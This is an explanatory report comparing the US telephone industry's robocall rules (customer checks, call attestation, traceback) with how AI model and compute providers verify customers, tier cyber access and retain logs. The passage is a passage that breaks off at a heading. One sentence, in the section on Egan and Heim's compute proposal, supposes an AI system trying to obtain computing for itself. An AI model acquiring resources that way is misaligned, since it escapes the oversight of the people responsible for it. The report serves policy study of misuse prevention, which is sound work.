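# Can AI model and compute providers identify and trace customers who misuse their services? Evidence from the telephone industry

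## What are customer checks, attestation and traceback, and why were phone carriers made to run them?

Companies on a shared network use customer checks, attestation and traceback to keep track of who is using it. In a customer check (know-your-customer, or KYC), a company establishes who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before and while serving them. An attestation is the company's signed statement to other companies of how well it knows that customer. In a traceback, an investigator follows a suspect call back, company by company, to the customer who started it. Banks have long run KYC checks under laws against money laundering. Telephone carriers in the United States now have to do all three because of illegal robocalls.

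Companies that sell access to AI models, or rent out the chips and data centres behind them, face much the same problem as phone carriers. Strangers buy a powerful service online, a few of them use it for fraud or hacking, and the seller may not know who they are. Carriers have had these duties for several years, so their record may show whether AI companies could do the same.

### One robocall and its path

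A robocall is a phone call that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice. US law forbids such calls to homes and mobile phones unless the person called has agreed to them or an exemption applies, such as the one for emergencies.

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent voters a recorded phone message in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. Kramer had paid someone $150 to make the recording. Caller ID showed the number of a prominent local political operative unconnected to Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. Its report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), describes the case.

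Kramer's calls entered the network through Lingo Telecom, so Lingo was the originating carrier, the one that accepts a call from the customer making it. An originating carrier has no line of its own to most of the phones in the country, so it hands many calls to an intermediate carrier, which may hand them to another, until they reach the terminating carrier, which serves the person being called. Each company in the chain is a hop. If a call comes from abroad, the first US carrier to take it is a gateway carrier. Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, told a House subcommittee that a call sometimes passes through half a dozen carriers or more. Bercu directs the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), the carrier-run body that traces suspected illegal calls.

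The caller's equipment or the originating carrier fills in the number that appears on the victim's screen. The network doesn't need this number to connect the call, and for a long time nothing in the network checked it. Falsifying the number is called spoofing. Some spoofing is lawful. For example, a business may show its main number on calls from a line it uses only for dialling out. Spoofing is illegal when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

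So when a victim reported a spoofed number, it pointed investigators to the wrong person. To find the real caller, they had to combine records from every carrier that handled the call, because each carrier knows only which company sent it the call. They started with the terminating carrier, learned which company came before it, went to that company, and repeated the process until they reached the source. According to the FCC, each step originally took a separate subpoena, so investigators needed six subpoenas to identify the caller if the call had passed through six carriers.

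Meanwhile, calls had become almost free. Fifty years ago, a domestic long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and carriers rounded up to the full minute. Wholesale rates to US mobile phones are now below a penny a minute, and many carriers bill in six-second steps, so a call that the victim hangs up on costs almost nothing. Calling over the internet (Voice over Internet Protocol, or VoIP) also made it easy to become a carrier. The FCC describes VoIP companies that depend on robocall traffic and operate with minimal staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices. The ITG encountered 270 carriers for the first time in 2023 and another 275 in 2024.

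### What the TRACED Act changed

By Bercu's figures, robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, rose from about 1.7 million in 2014 to 4.5 million in 2017 and were still just under 4 million before Congress acted. The *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (TRACED Act) became law on December 30, 2019.

Carriers had already begun to sign and trace calls voluntarily before the Act directed the FCC to make them sign calls. The Act also set deadlines for the FCC. According to the Social Security Administration's summary of the Act, the FCC had 90 days to write rules for registering a consortium that would trace suspected illegal robocalls. Only one consortium would be registered, and the FCC chose the ITG on July 27, 2020 and has kept it since, according to the agency's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information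 on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026). The Act also let the FCC propose a fine for an illegal robocall without first sending a warning, and extended the time it had to pursue intentional violations from one year to four.

Most of the duties that matter here are in rules that the FCC has written since then, piece by piece.

### Signed calls

Call signing, which follows technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN, was meant to counter false caller ID numbers. The federal rule, the eCFR's *Caller ID authentication*, required carriers to use these standards on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021, with some exceptions.

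The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how attestation works. When a customer places a call, the originating carrier creates a digital record containing the caller's number, the carrier's own name and an attestation. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key and puts it into the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key. At the far end, the terminating carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, it knows which company vouched for the number and that nobody altered the record on the way.

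The attestation has three grades:

- A, or full: the carrier put the call onto the network, can identify the customer through a direct relationship, and has verified that this customer may use this number.
- B, or partial: the carrier put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- C, or gateway: the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when it takes in a call from abroad. The standards also permit a C when a carrier cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

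The grade covers only the customer's identity and right to use the number, not what the caller will say, so a scammer who calls from a number that is properly theirs qualifies for an A. A low grade means that the signing carrier cannot rule out a false number, though the number may still be genuine.

Terminating carriers feed the grades into the software that decides which calls to block or label as spam. The signature also helps with tracing because it includes the signing company's name.

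To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate, a digital document that ties its key to its name. To get one, it must first hold a token from the system's Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv. An industry board, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions for the token: a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an assigned company number, and a certification about call signing or robocall prevention. Eleven approved Certification Authorities issue the certificates, which expire, so carriers need a valid token each time they renew. A carrier may hire another firm to do the signing, but under the eCFR text the carrier must choose every grade itself and use its own certificate, so the signature still identifies that carrier.

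The grade is still the carrier's own word. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls.

### Knowing the customer, and the carrier next door

Only the originating carrier deals directly with the caller, so only it can vouch for them. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gives this as the reason for putting the know-your-customer (KYC) duty on the originating carrier: it can screen customers before they make any calls, and a call that never enters the network doesn't need to be blocked or traced.

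The FCC introduced the KYC rule in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2021), an order meant to make carriers "better police their networks". The one-sentence rule, as printed in the eCFR, requires a carrier to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls through its network. Those measures include "knowing its customers and exercising due diligence" so that nobody uses its services for illegal traffic.

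The rule contains no list of documents. When the FCC adopted it, the agency told carriers that they could comply in a number of ways, provided that they knew their customers and that their measures actually restricted illegal calling. It also recommended being careful with customers who want to place very large numbers of calls.

The idea comes from banking, where the rules are much more specific. Before opening an account, a US bank must collect a name, a physical address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It must verify these within a reasonable time, check whether the customer appears on federal lists of known or suspected terrorists, and keep the information for five years after the account closes. The settlement that Lingo signed after the New Hampshire calls comes closer to this standard. Lingo agreed to obtain, among other things, each business customer's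 legal name and place of formation with records to prove them, a recent certificate of good standing, any federal tax number, a physical address, the kind of goods or services it offers, and evidence that the business exists, such as a website or a shop front. These requirements apply only to Lingo, but in April 2026 the FCC asked for comment on minimum requirements for every originating carrier.

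KYC is weak when the originating carrier profits from robocalls, because that carrier will not check its customers closely. Carriers further along the call's path cannot check those customers, since they have no contact with them, but they do know which company sends them the traffic and can refuse it. The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule therefore requires each carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that any carrier that sends it calls directly, "foreign or domestic", is not using it to bring a high volume of illegal traffic onto the US network.

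This rule is narrower than the KYC rule. It requires a carrier to vet only the carrier that hands it calls directly, and it concerns high volumes of illegal traffic, so an occasional illegal call does not put a carrier in breach. The FCC first imposed the rule on gateway carriers and extended it to all carriers in 2023. The current rule does not specify what this vetting involves, but the FCC proposed specifying it in May 2026.

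### The register and the duty to answer

Carriers can vet their neighbours by looking them up in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which began as a fix for a gap in call signing. The TRACED Act gave carriers extra time to start signing calls if they would suffer undue hardship or ran older, non-internet equipment, on which STIR/SHAKEN does not work. In the meantime, they had to run a programme against robocalls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that when the database opened in April 2021, originating and terminating carriers had to certify publicly how far they had got with signing, and those with extra time had to publish their plans for reducing robocalls.

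The FCC then widened the filing requirement until it covered every carrier in a call's path. Each must now submit business details, certifications and a plan describing how it vets the carriers that send it calls directly. The database holds over 11,000 filings. Under a companion rule, a carrier may accept calls directly from another carrier only if that carrier's filing is in the database. Removal therefore cuts a company off from the US phone network, so a listing works something like a licence, although a carrier gets one by filing a form.

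The last duty, answering traceback requests, deals with the chain of subpoenas. Carriers have had to answer these requests promptly since May 2021, and all carriers have had to answer fully within 24 hours since January 8, 2024. A request may come from the FCC, from civil or criminal law enforcement, or from the ITG. Only business days count toward the 24 hours, so a request received at 3 p.m. on a Friday is due by 3 p.m. on Monday. On November 13, 2026, the FCC gave US carriers two days to stop taking calls from eight companies that had ignored multiple requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

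A traceback begins with a particular call. Carriers on the ITG's steering committee, call-analytics firms, enforcement agencies and businesses whose names appear in scams can all submit one. The ITG takes it up if the source is credible, the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case is worth the effort. It notifies the terminating carrier through an online portal, and that carrier looks up which company sent it the call and enters the name. Each carrier named does the same until the trace reaches the originating carrier or a dead end. The ITG has no power to punish anyone, but it may then refer the case to the FCC, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

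### The AI chain beside the phone chain

A request to an AI model also passes through several companies. Suppose someone asks a writing app to draft an email. The app maker's server sends the text through an API (a programming interface) to a model provider, the company that runs the model, along with a key that identifies the app maker's account. The model provider may own the chips it uses, but it often rents them from a cloud company, which may in turn lease some of them from another firm. Resellers, which buy access to a model or to computing power and sell it on, with or without permission, can add more companies to the chain.

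As on the phone network, each company mostly knows only those it deals with directly. The app maker has the user's login and perhaps their payment card details. The model provider has the app maker's account and the text of the request, and may know nothing else about the user. The cloud company knows the model provider as a customer, and if the cloud company leases its chips, their owner knows the cloud company.

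In AI, the counterpart of the originating carrier is whichever company has the end user as its direct customer, and that depends on how the service is sold. If a person subscribes to a chatbot or buys API access from its maker, that company is the model provider. If they come through an app or a reseller, it is the app maker or reseller. The model provider is then roughly in the position of an intermediate carrier, able to vet the company next to it but not the end user. Large cloud companies also sell access to models that other companies developed, as Amazon does with Anthropic's, and in those sales the cloud company holds the customer's account. When a customer rents chips to train or run their own model, there is no model provider in the chain. The compute provider, which rents out the chips, is then the first and perhaps the only company that could ask who they are.

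| | Phone call | Request to a model | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Caller | End user | Customer training or running a model |
| Company with the direct account | Originating carrier | Model provider, or the app maker, reseller or cloud that sold the access | Compute provider or reseller |
| Companies further along | Intermediate carriers | Model provider (if another company sold the access), cloud, chip owner | Cloud (if a reseller sold the access), chip owner |
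| Where the harm appears | At the terminating carrier's customer | Usually outside the chain | Usually outside the chain |

The bottom row shows a real difference between the two industries. When a scam call arrives at a carrier, the carrier has a record of the call and of the company that sent it. When a model writes a scam email, the email goes back to the person who asked for it and later reaches the victim without passing through any AI company. But a model provider has access to the content, at least for a moment, because its own system reads the request and writes the reply, whereas a carrier only transmits other people's conversations.

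### Identifying, detecting and attributing

Discussions of misuse often run together three tasks that call for different information and come at different times.

Identifying a customer means establishing who they are. This happens mostly at sign-up, before any misuse, and every customer has to go through it, including the great majority who will never misuse the service. KYC is a form of identification. KYUP applies the same idea to companies, and an attestation passes the result to others.

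Detecting misuse means noticing that a particular use is harmful, which doesn't require knowing who the user is. On the phone network, analytics firms such as YouMail and Nomorobo do much of this work by scoring calls for signs of fraud. YouMail's customers can flag a voicemail from a robocaller, and YouMail passes the recording and the call details to the ITG without knowing who made the call. A model provider does the same kind of work when it uses software to scan prompts and outputs for, say, attempts to write malicious code.

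Attribution starts with a known harm and works back to the customer responsible. Bercu describes a case from May 2025 in which the West Virginia State Police were investigating an anonymous telephone threat against a rural high school but could not tell which carrier to ask about it. The call was recognizable as harmful without any software, but the police needed a traceback to identify the originating carrier and the calling number.

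A company can do well at one of these and badly at another. A carrier may hold complete identity records for a customer and never look at what that customer sends. A traceback may succeed at every hop and still end at an account in an invented name, so attribution depends on how well the carrier identified the customer months earlier. A model provider that finds misuse in its own records can attribute it to an account almost automatically, because the request came in under that account. An investigator who has only the finished phishing email has a much harder task, and may not know which model provider to ask.

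## What do AI model providers know about their customers?

Model providers can see nearly everything their customers do with a model, but they have usually checked very little about who those customers are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets people open a free account without giving billing information, according to its help page for security professionals, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Each prompt then reaches Anthropic from a network address and under a login or API key.

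OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and outputs, from what it calls system data. System data includes account information, billing, usage statistics, support requests and profiles of people who use the service directly. The profiles do not cover people who use the model through another company's app.

| What the provider may have | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Email address | Someone controls that mailbox |
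| Payment details | Someone can pay from that card or bank account |
| Network address | Where the connection appeared to come from |
| Login or API key | Whoever sent the request holds that account's credentials |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked for and received |
| Government ID and selfie | Which person stood behind the account on the day of the check |

Only the ID check gives the provider some reason to believe a customer's name, and the ID may still be forged or borrowed.

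### An account is not yet a known customer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage, which is when a trained model answers requests. The ratings run from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and are based on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, in less detail, Amazon as of May 2026. The technology behind fifteen of the twenty is already in commercial use. One of these fifteen is "authenticated account identity and request tracing", which Ansari explicitly separates from "full regulatory KYC". A provider that authenticates accounts can tell that two requests came from the same account, but it needs know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out whose account it is.

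Access control is also among the fifteen, but much of it depends on what customers have paid. Ansari notes that OpenAI's API customers move up usage tiers once they have paid $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. OpenAI therefore knows that a heavy user has paid before, which helps it avoid unpaid bills but does little to identify the customer.

A high readiness rating means that a product exists, so Ansari separately assessed whether each mechanism would work against someone trying to defeat it. The assessment considered four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the company deploying it, the end user, and someone who retrains or builds on it), each at three levels of capability. Account identity was relevant to six of the twelve combinations, and Ansari rated it adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. The mechanisms generally worked only when the deploying company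 cooperated and the user had low or medium capability. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

### Who has to show ID

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that use its API. Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* described it as a way for developers to unlock the most advanced models. The current version has two parts, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, and customers may have to complete either or both before using certain models, features or programmes.

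In the business check, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name, address, official documents, how it uses or plans to use OpenAI's services and, if requested, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organisation for risk. In the identity check, a person photographs an original government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to vouch for many. Customers who fail can keep using the services they already had access to.

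The business check looks much like the one Lingo had to adopt after the New Hampshire robocalls. The listed requirements don't cover the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, although OpenAI may ask for more information. Ordinary users seldom face these checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company "occasionally" needs more information from users, such as a copy of a government ID.

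Anthropic began checking the identity of some users in April 2026, through the company Persona Identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

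Anthropic says it is introducing identity verification for "a few use cases". It may ask users to verify their identity when they try to access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the use cases.

In June 2026 Anthropic added the checks to its privacy policy, effective July 8. The policy now has a category called Verification Data, which can include a scan of the user's facial geometry. According to The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026), the checks apply to a "small subset" of flagged accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans). The change does not apply to Team and Enterprise plans or to the developer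 platform through which customers use the API.

Anthropic has a separate verification process for businesses, which API organisations must go through to get the looser safeguards it reserves for security professionals. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identifies every customer, and both ask for the most proof for the capabilities they consider most dangerous.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity work

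Both companies have gone furthest in cybersecurity, because the request alone often doesn't show whether a customer is a defender or an attacker. A tester hired to break into a bank's network and a criminal trying to do the same may both ask for a program that exploits a particular flaw. Refusing such requests would fail the tester, but complying may help the criminal. Evidence about who is asking, and whether they have permission, can help the provider distinguish between them.

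OpenAI's programme started as Trusted Access for Cyber and now goes by the name Daybreak. In OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company set out its premise that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Verified users gain fewer refusals and, at the top, models built for security work. OpenAI currently divides access as follows:

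| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and checking reported flaws | Authorised security assessments, controlled research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
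| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | No access | No access | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI runs the check through Persona, which Anthropic also uses. The check covers a government ID, further KYC checks and signals such as the health of the user's device.

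The individual also needs a hardware passkey, a physical device that stores a secret login credential and never releases it. OpenAI announced this requirement for September 1, 2026, but now gives October 1 as the deadline for people who already had access. The ID check connects a person to the account, and the passkey makes it much harder for a thief to use that account, since a stolen password is no longer enough. The owner can still hand the device to somebody else. Anyone who drops the security settings can lose approval and must repeat the identity check to get it back.

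At least once, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and told those users to apply again.

Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may vet the company without checking each employee's ID. The company's administrators then decide which staff get access. OpenAI knows which company it is dealing with, but relies on that company to know which employee is using the service, much as one phone carrier relies on another. To avoid adding more intermediaries, OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling the access or building it into products for outside users, though it runs a separate partner programme for such products.

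### Anthropic's tiers, and Google's terms

Anthropic split its Cyber Verification Program into three levels in October 2026. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access, for organisations whose staff test systems by attacking them, allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

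A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year and publishes information about its services. It also needs two testers with recognised certificates and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A company that exists only on paper would struggle to produce all this. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including that Anthropic couldn't confirm its identity or saw a risk that it would pass the capabilities on.

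Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) can also join the programme, but they must open an account with Anthropic and link it to their cloud account so that Anthropic can vet them directly. Members need separate approval to use their access on behalf of their own clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products whose users can send their own prompts to the model.

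Google Cloud requires customers to accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum before using certain powerful models from other companies, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The addendum gives Google the right to keep and review what customers send, but accepting it doesn't identify them. Google Cloud also lists a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon model labelled "Cyber Permissive".

### Checking everyone or checking by risk

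Two papers argue for tiered access, with stricter controls on riskier models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use low-risk educational AI anonymously, with no traceability. It would register users of more capable research systems and record their use, and reserve the most powerful systems for vetted organisations, with full logging. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed something similar for cyber defenders. Applicants would undergo KYC checks of their legal status and security practices, then log in with hardware keys. For the riskiest models, they might have to work at secured terminals inside controlled buildings.

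One reason to check customers according to risk is that a universal check would take time and privacy from every honest customer. Another is that no provider could read test reports and client references for every ordinary user. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, and says that high demand is already slowing Red Team reviews. Risk-based checks can also give customers a reason to cooperate, because a verified security researcher gets a more useful model, whereas a phone customer who passes KYC gets the same phone line as before.

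A provider that checks customers by risk learns nothing new about people whose misuse needs no restricted capability. For example, an anonymous user in the lowest tier of the MAIAM proposal could ask for a persuasive scam email. The approach also relies on the model refusing dangerous requests from everyone who hasn't been checked. If an unverified user gets a dangerous answer anyway, the provider has supplied the capability it meant to restrict and doesn't know who received it. Checking by risk therefore seems sensible for serious hacking but poorly suited to cheap fraud, the kind of misuse that most resembles robocalling.

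The main AI rules in Europe, the United States and Britain don't settle whether providers must check who their customers are. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that has since been revoked, and Britain's voluntary code for advanced AI. Each sets its thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, and Ansari found that none addresses inference, so none of these thresholds triggers a duty to run KYC on people who use a model. The comparison doesn't cover every statute, and it leaves out China, where real-name rules apply to many online services. Anthropic gives compliance with legal obligations as one purpose of its identity checks but doesn't name a law. Federal rules require US phone carriers to run KYC, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves whom to check and can change that decision.

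### How long the evidence lasts

A verified name helps an investigator only if something connects the harm to that customer's account. That connection usually has to come from the prompts and outputs, most of which providers delete quickly.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, outputs and the results of automated safety checks. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic also deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer or needs them for enforcement or legal reasons. When its automated systems flag a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

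Google's retention periods are less clear. Ansari found a standard period of 90 days and a 60-day period for designated advanced models. The 60-day figure matches Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which lets Google store prompts and outputs for that long and have staff read them where necessary. But Google states in its technical documentation that it logs all prompts and responses to these models for up to 30 days, so 60 days appears to be the contractual maximum. For some of its less restricted services, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging by default and lets other customers apply for an exemption.

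| | Default for API or cloud use | Most capable models | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days | Flagged text up to two years; zero data retention for some customers |
| Google Cloud | 90 days, as Ansari found | Up to 30 days in the documentation, 60 in the contract | Some customers exempt from standard logging |

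Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a phishing email on January 9, and the victim's investigators bring the email to the right provider on March 1. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, it deleted its log of the email on February 8. It may still have records of which accounts were active on January 9 and how much they used the model, but it can no longer search for the account that produced the email. Having a verified passport for every account wouldn't help, because the provider wouldn't know which account to look up.

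Once a provider has deleted a conversation at the end of its retention period, it can trace the misuse to a customer in only two cases, however well it knows its customers. Investigators may already have the account from another source, such as an API key on a seized computer, and then the provider's identity records are enough. Or the provider's systems may have flagged the conversation before it was deleted and kept a copy.

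Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs after processing the request. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved, who are likely to be among the businesses it knows best. But an approved customer may run an app with thousands of users. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for those users' conduct, and may have neither the users' names nor their prompts.

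Short retention also makes misuse harder to notice. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives spying and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that may show up only across many requests. Anthropic has therefore required at least 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models since June 9, 2026, including when customers use them through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended the rule to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

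Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let an outside company hold their data, which OpenAI saw as a business opportunity. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. In the version for zero-retention customers, prompts and outputs stay on customer-controlled infrastructure, and automated systems look for patterns across them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

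Anthropic has since announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers will be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that alerts will go straight to them, with no need for Anthropic's staff to review anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use some of the restricted models with zero data retention.

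Both designs should help when an outsider steals a company's credentials, because the company has a strong reason to search its logs. They help much less when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the suspect then holds the evidence. A phone carrier must answer a traceback request within 24 hours, whereas OpenAI says its customers "can choose to share" relevant information. OpenAI does reserve the right to start keeping a particular customer's flagged content when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, but its terms require it to notify that customer in writing first.

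## What must compute providers find out about their customers?

A compute provider rents out machines and usually doesn't see what customers run on them, so it is less able than a model provider to notice misuse. But it knows how many chips each customer has rented, and US regulators have built their rules around that number. The main duty took effect on November 19, 2026. It applies when a data centre abroad lets companies from China and certain other countries use several hundred advanced chips, so it does almost nothing about a fraudster who rents a single server.

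### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, distinguishes three technical tasks: identity verification, workload classification (working out what kind of job a customer is running) and compute accounting (measuring how much computing the customer uses).

Compute accounting is the easiest of these because cloud companies already charge for each chip by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that a provider can convert these chip-hours into a total number of operations (single steps of arithmetic). Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training. The customer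 can therefore have done at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that format, which the provider can calculate without seeing the customer's code or data.

Companies shouldn't be much harder to identify than individuals. Egan and Heim expected companies to have the necessary papers at hand, since their banks already require them, and a provider can compare the papers with government registers. But a provider that asks only for what it needs to bill the customer may know little more than an email address, a payment card and a network address.

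It is much harder to find out what the computing is for. A provider can ask, but Egan and Heim noted that it can't easily verify the answer. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. A provider also can't be sure of the purpose from the amount of computing, because training a large model and running one for many users can both use a lot of chips.

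Egan and Heim suggested using the size and type of the chip cluster, how its chips are networked, and the chip-hours, all of which a provider knows from the order. Training a large model usually takes many tightly connected chips running almost nonstop for weeks, whereas the load on a public chatbot rises and falls with demand. A provider might guess from such clues whether a customer is training a model or running one, but not whether the work is harmful, because a model uses chips in much the same way whether it writes scam emails or honest advertisements.

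| What the provider wants to know | Its evidence | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Company papers, owners' names, payment details | Good if the provider asks for the papers and checks them |
| How much computing the customer uses | Type and number of chips, hours billed | Nearly exact |
| Whether the customer is training or running a model | Cluster type, networking, pattern of use | An informed guess |
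| What the work is for | The customer's own statement | Hard to verify |

### Early attempts at a rule for cloud customers

Hacking first led the US government to seek identity checks on cloud customers. On January 19, 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the order, foreign hackers were renting US servers, sometimes through foreign resellers, and moving on before officials could obtain records through the courts. Phone investigators had the same trouble when they needed a separate subpoena for each carrier that had handled a call.

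Egan and Heim instead wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful AI models. They noted that US cloud companies had no obligation to verify customers before renting them advanced chips. They proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for any customer whose total computing reached the amount used to train a model such as GPT-4. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and expected only a handful of models to reach that threshold at first.

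Those few customers might have had to provide proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For each beneficial owner, the provider would have collected a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. Egan and Heim borrowed the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Collecting owners' details goes further than the settlement with Lingo, the carrier in the New Hampshire robocall case, which listed checks on the business itself. Customers would also have described what they wanted the computing for, and the provider would, where relevant, have investigated anyone they sublet it to.

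The provider would then watch for changes, such as a large increase in computing purchases by a customer who had described a small project. It would report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. Egan and Heim also wanted checks that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly in case an AI system tried to obtain computing for itself.

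In July 2023, a bill in Congress proposed to stop companies from giving users in China or Macau remote access to restricted chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought it would make US cloud companies lose business and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They also argued that cloud access is easier to control than a shipped chip. A seller can't recall an exported chip or see what its owner does with it, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

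In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that addressed both hacking and powerful AI. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses, however little the customer rented. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. The rule was meant for foreign customers, but a company can't know who is foreign without asking everyone. Of these proposals, it came closest to the phone carriers' KYC duty, because it would have covered even a hacker who rented one cheap server.

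The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

Another late Biden measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it added a "red flag" for cloud providers that helped to train certain advanced models, depending on where the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. In export law, a red flag is a sign of possible trouble that a seller must look into before going ahead. Commerce never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

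Congress meanwhile took up the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce directly control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it then needed the Senate's approval. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce cited an older law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for its November 2026 rule.

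Chip export licences can also require KYC. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the conditions Commerce set in January 2026 for licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Under the Federal Register text (2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The applicant must also list remote users in certain countries. These checks are conditions of a particular licence, so they don't bind cloud companies in general.

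### Why renting escaped the chip controls

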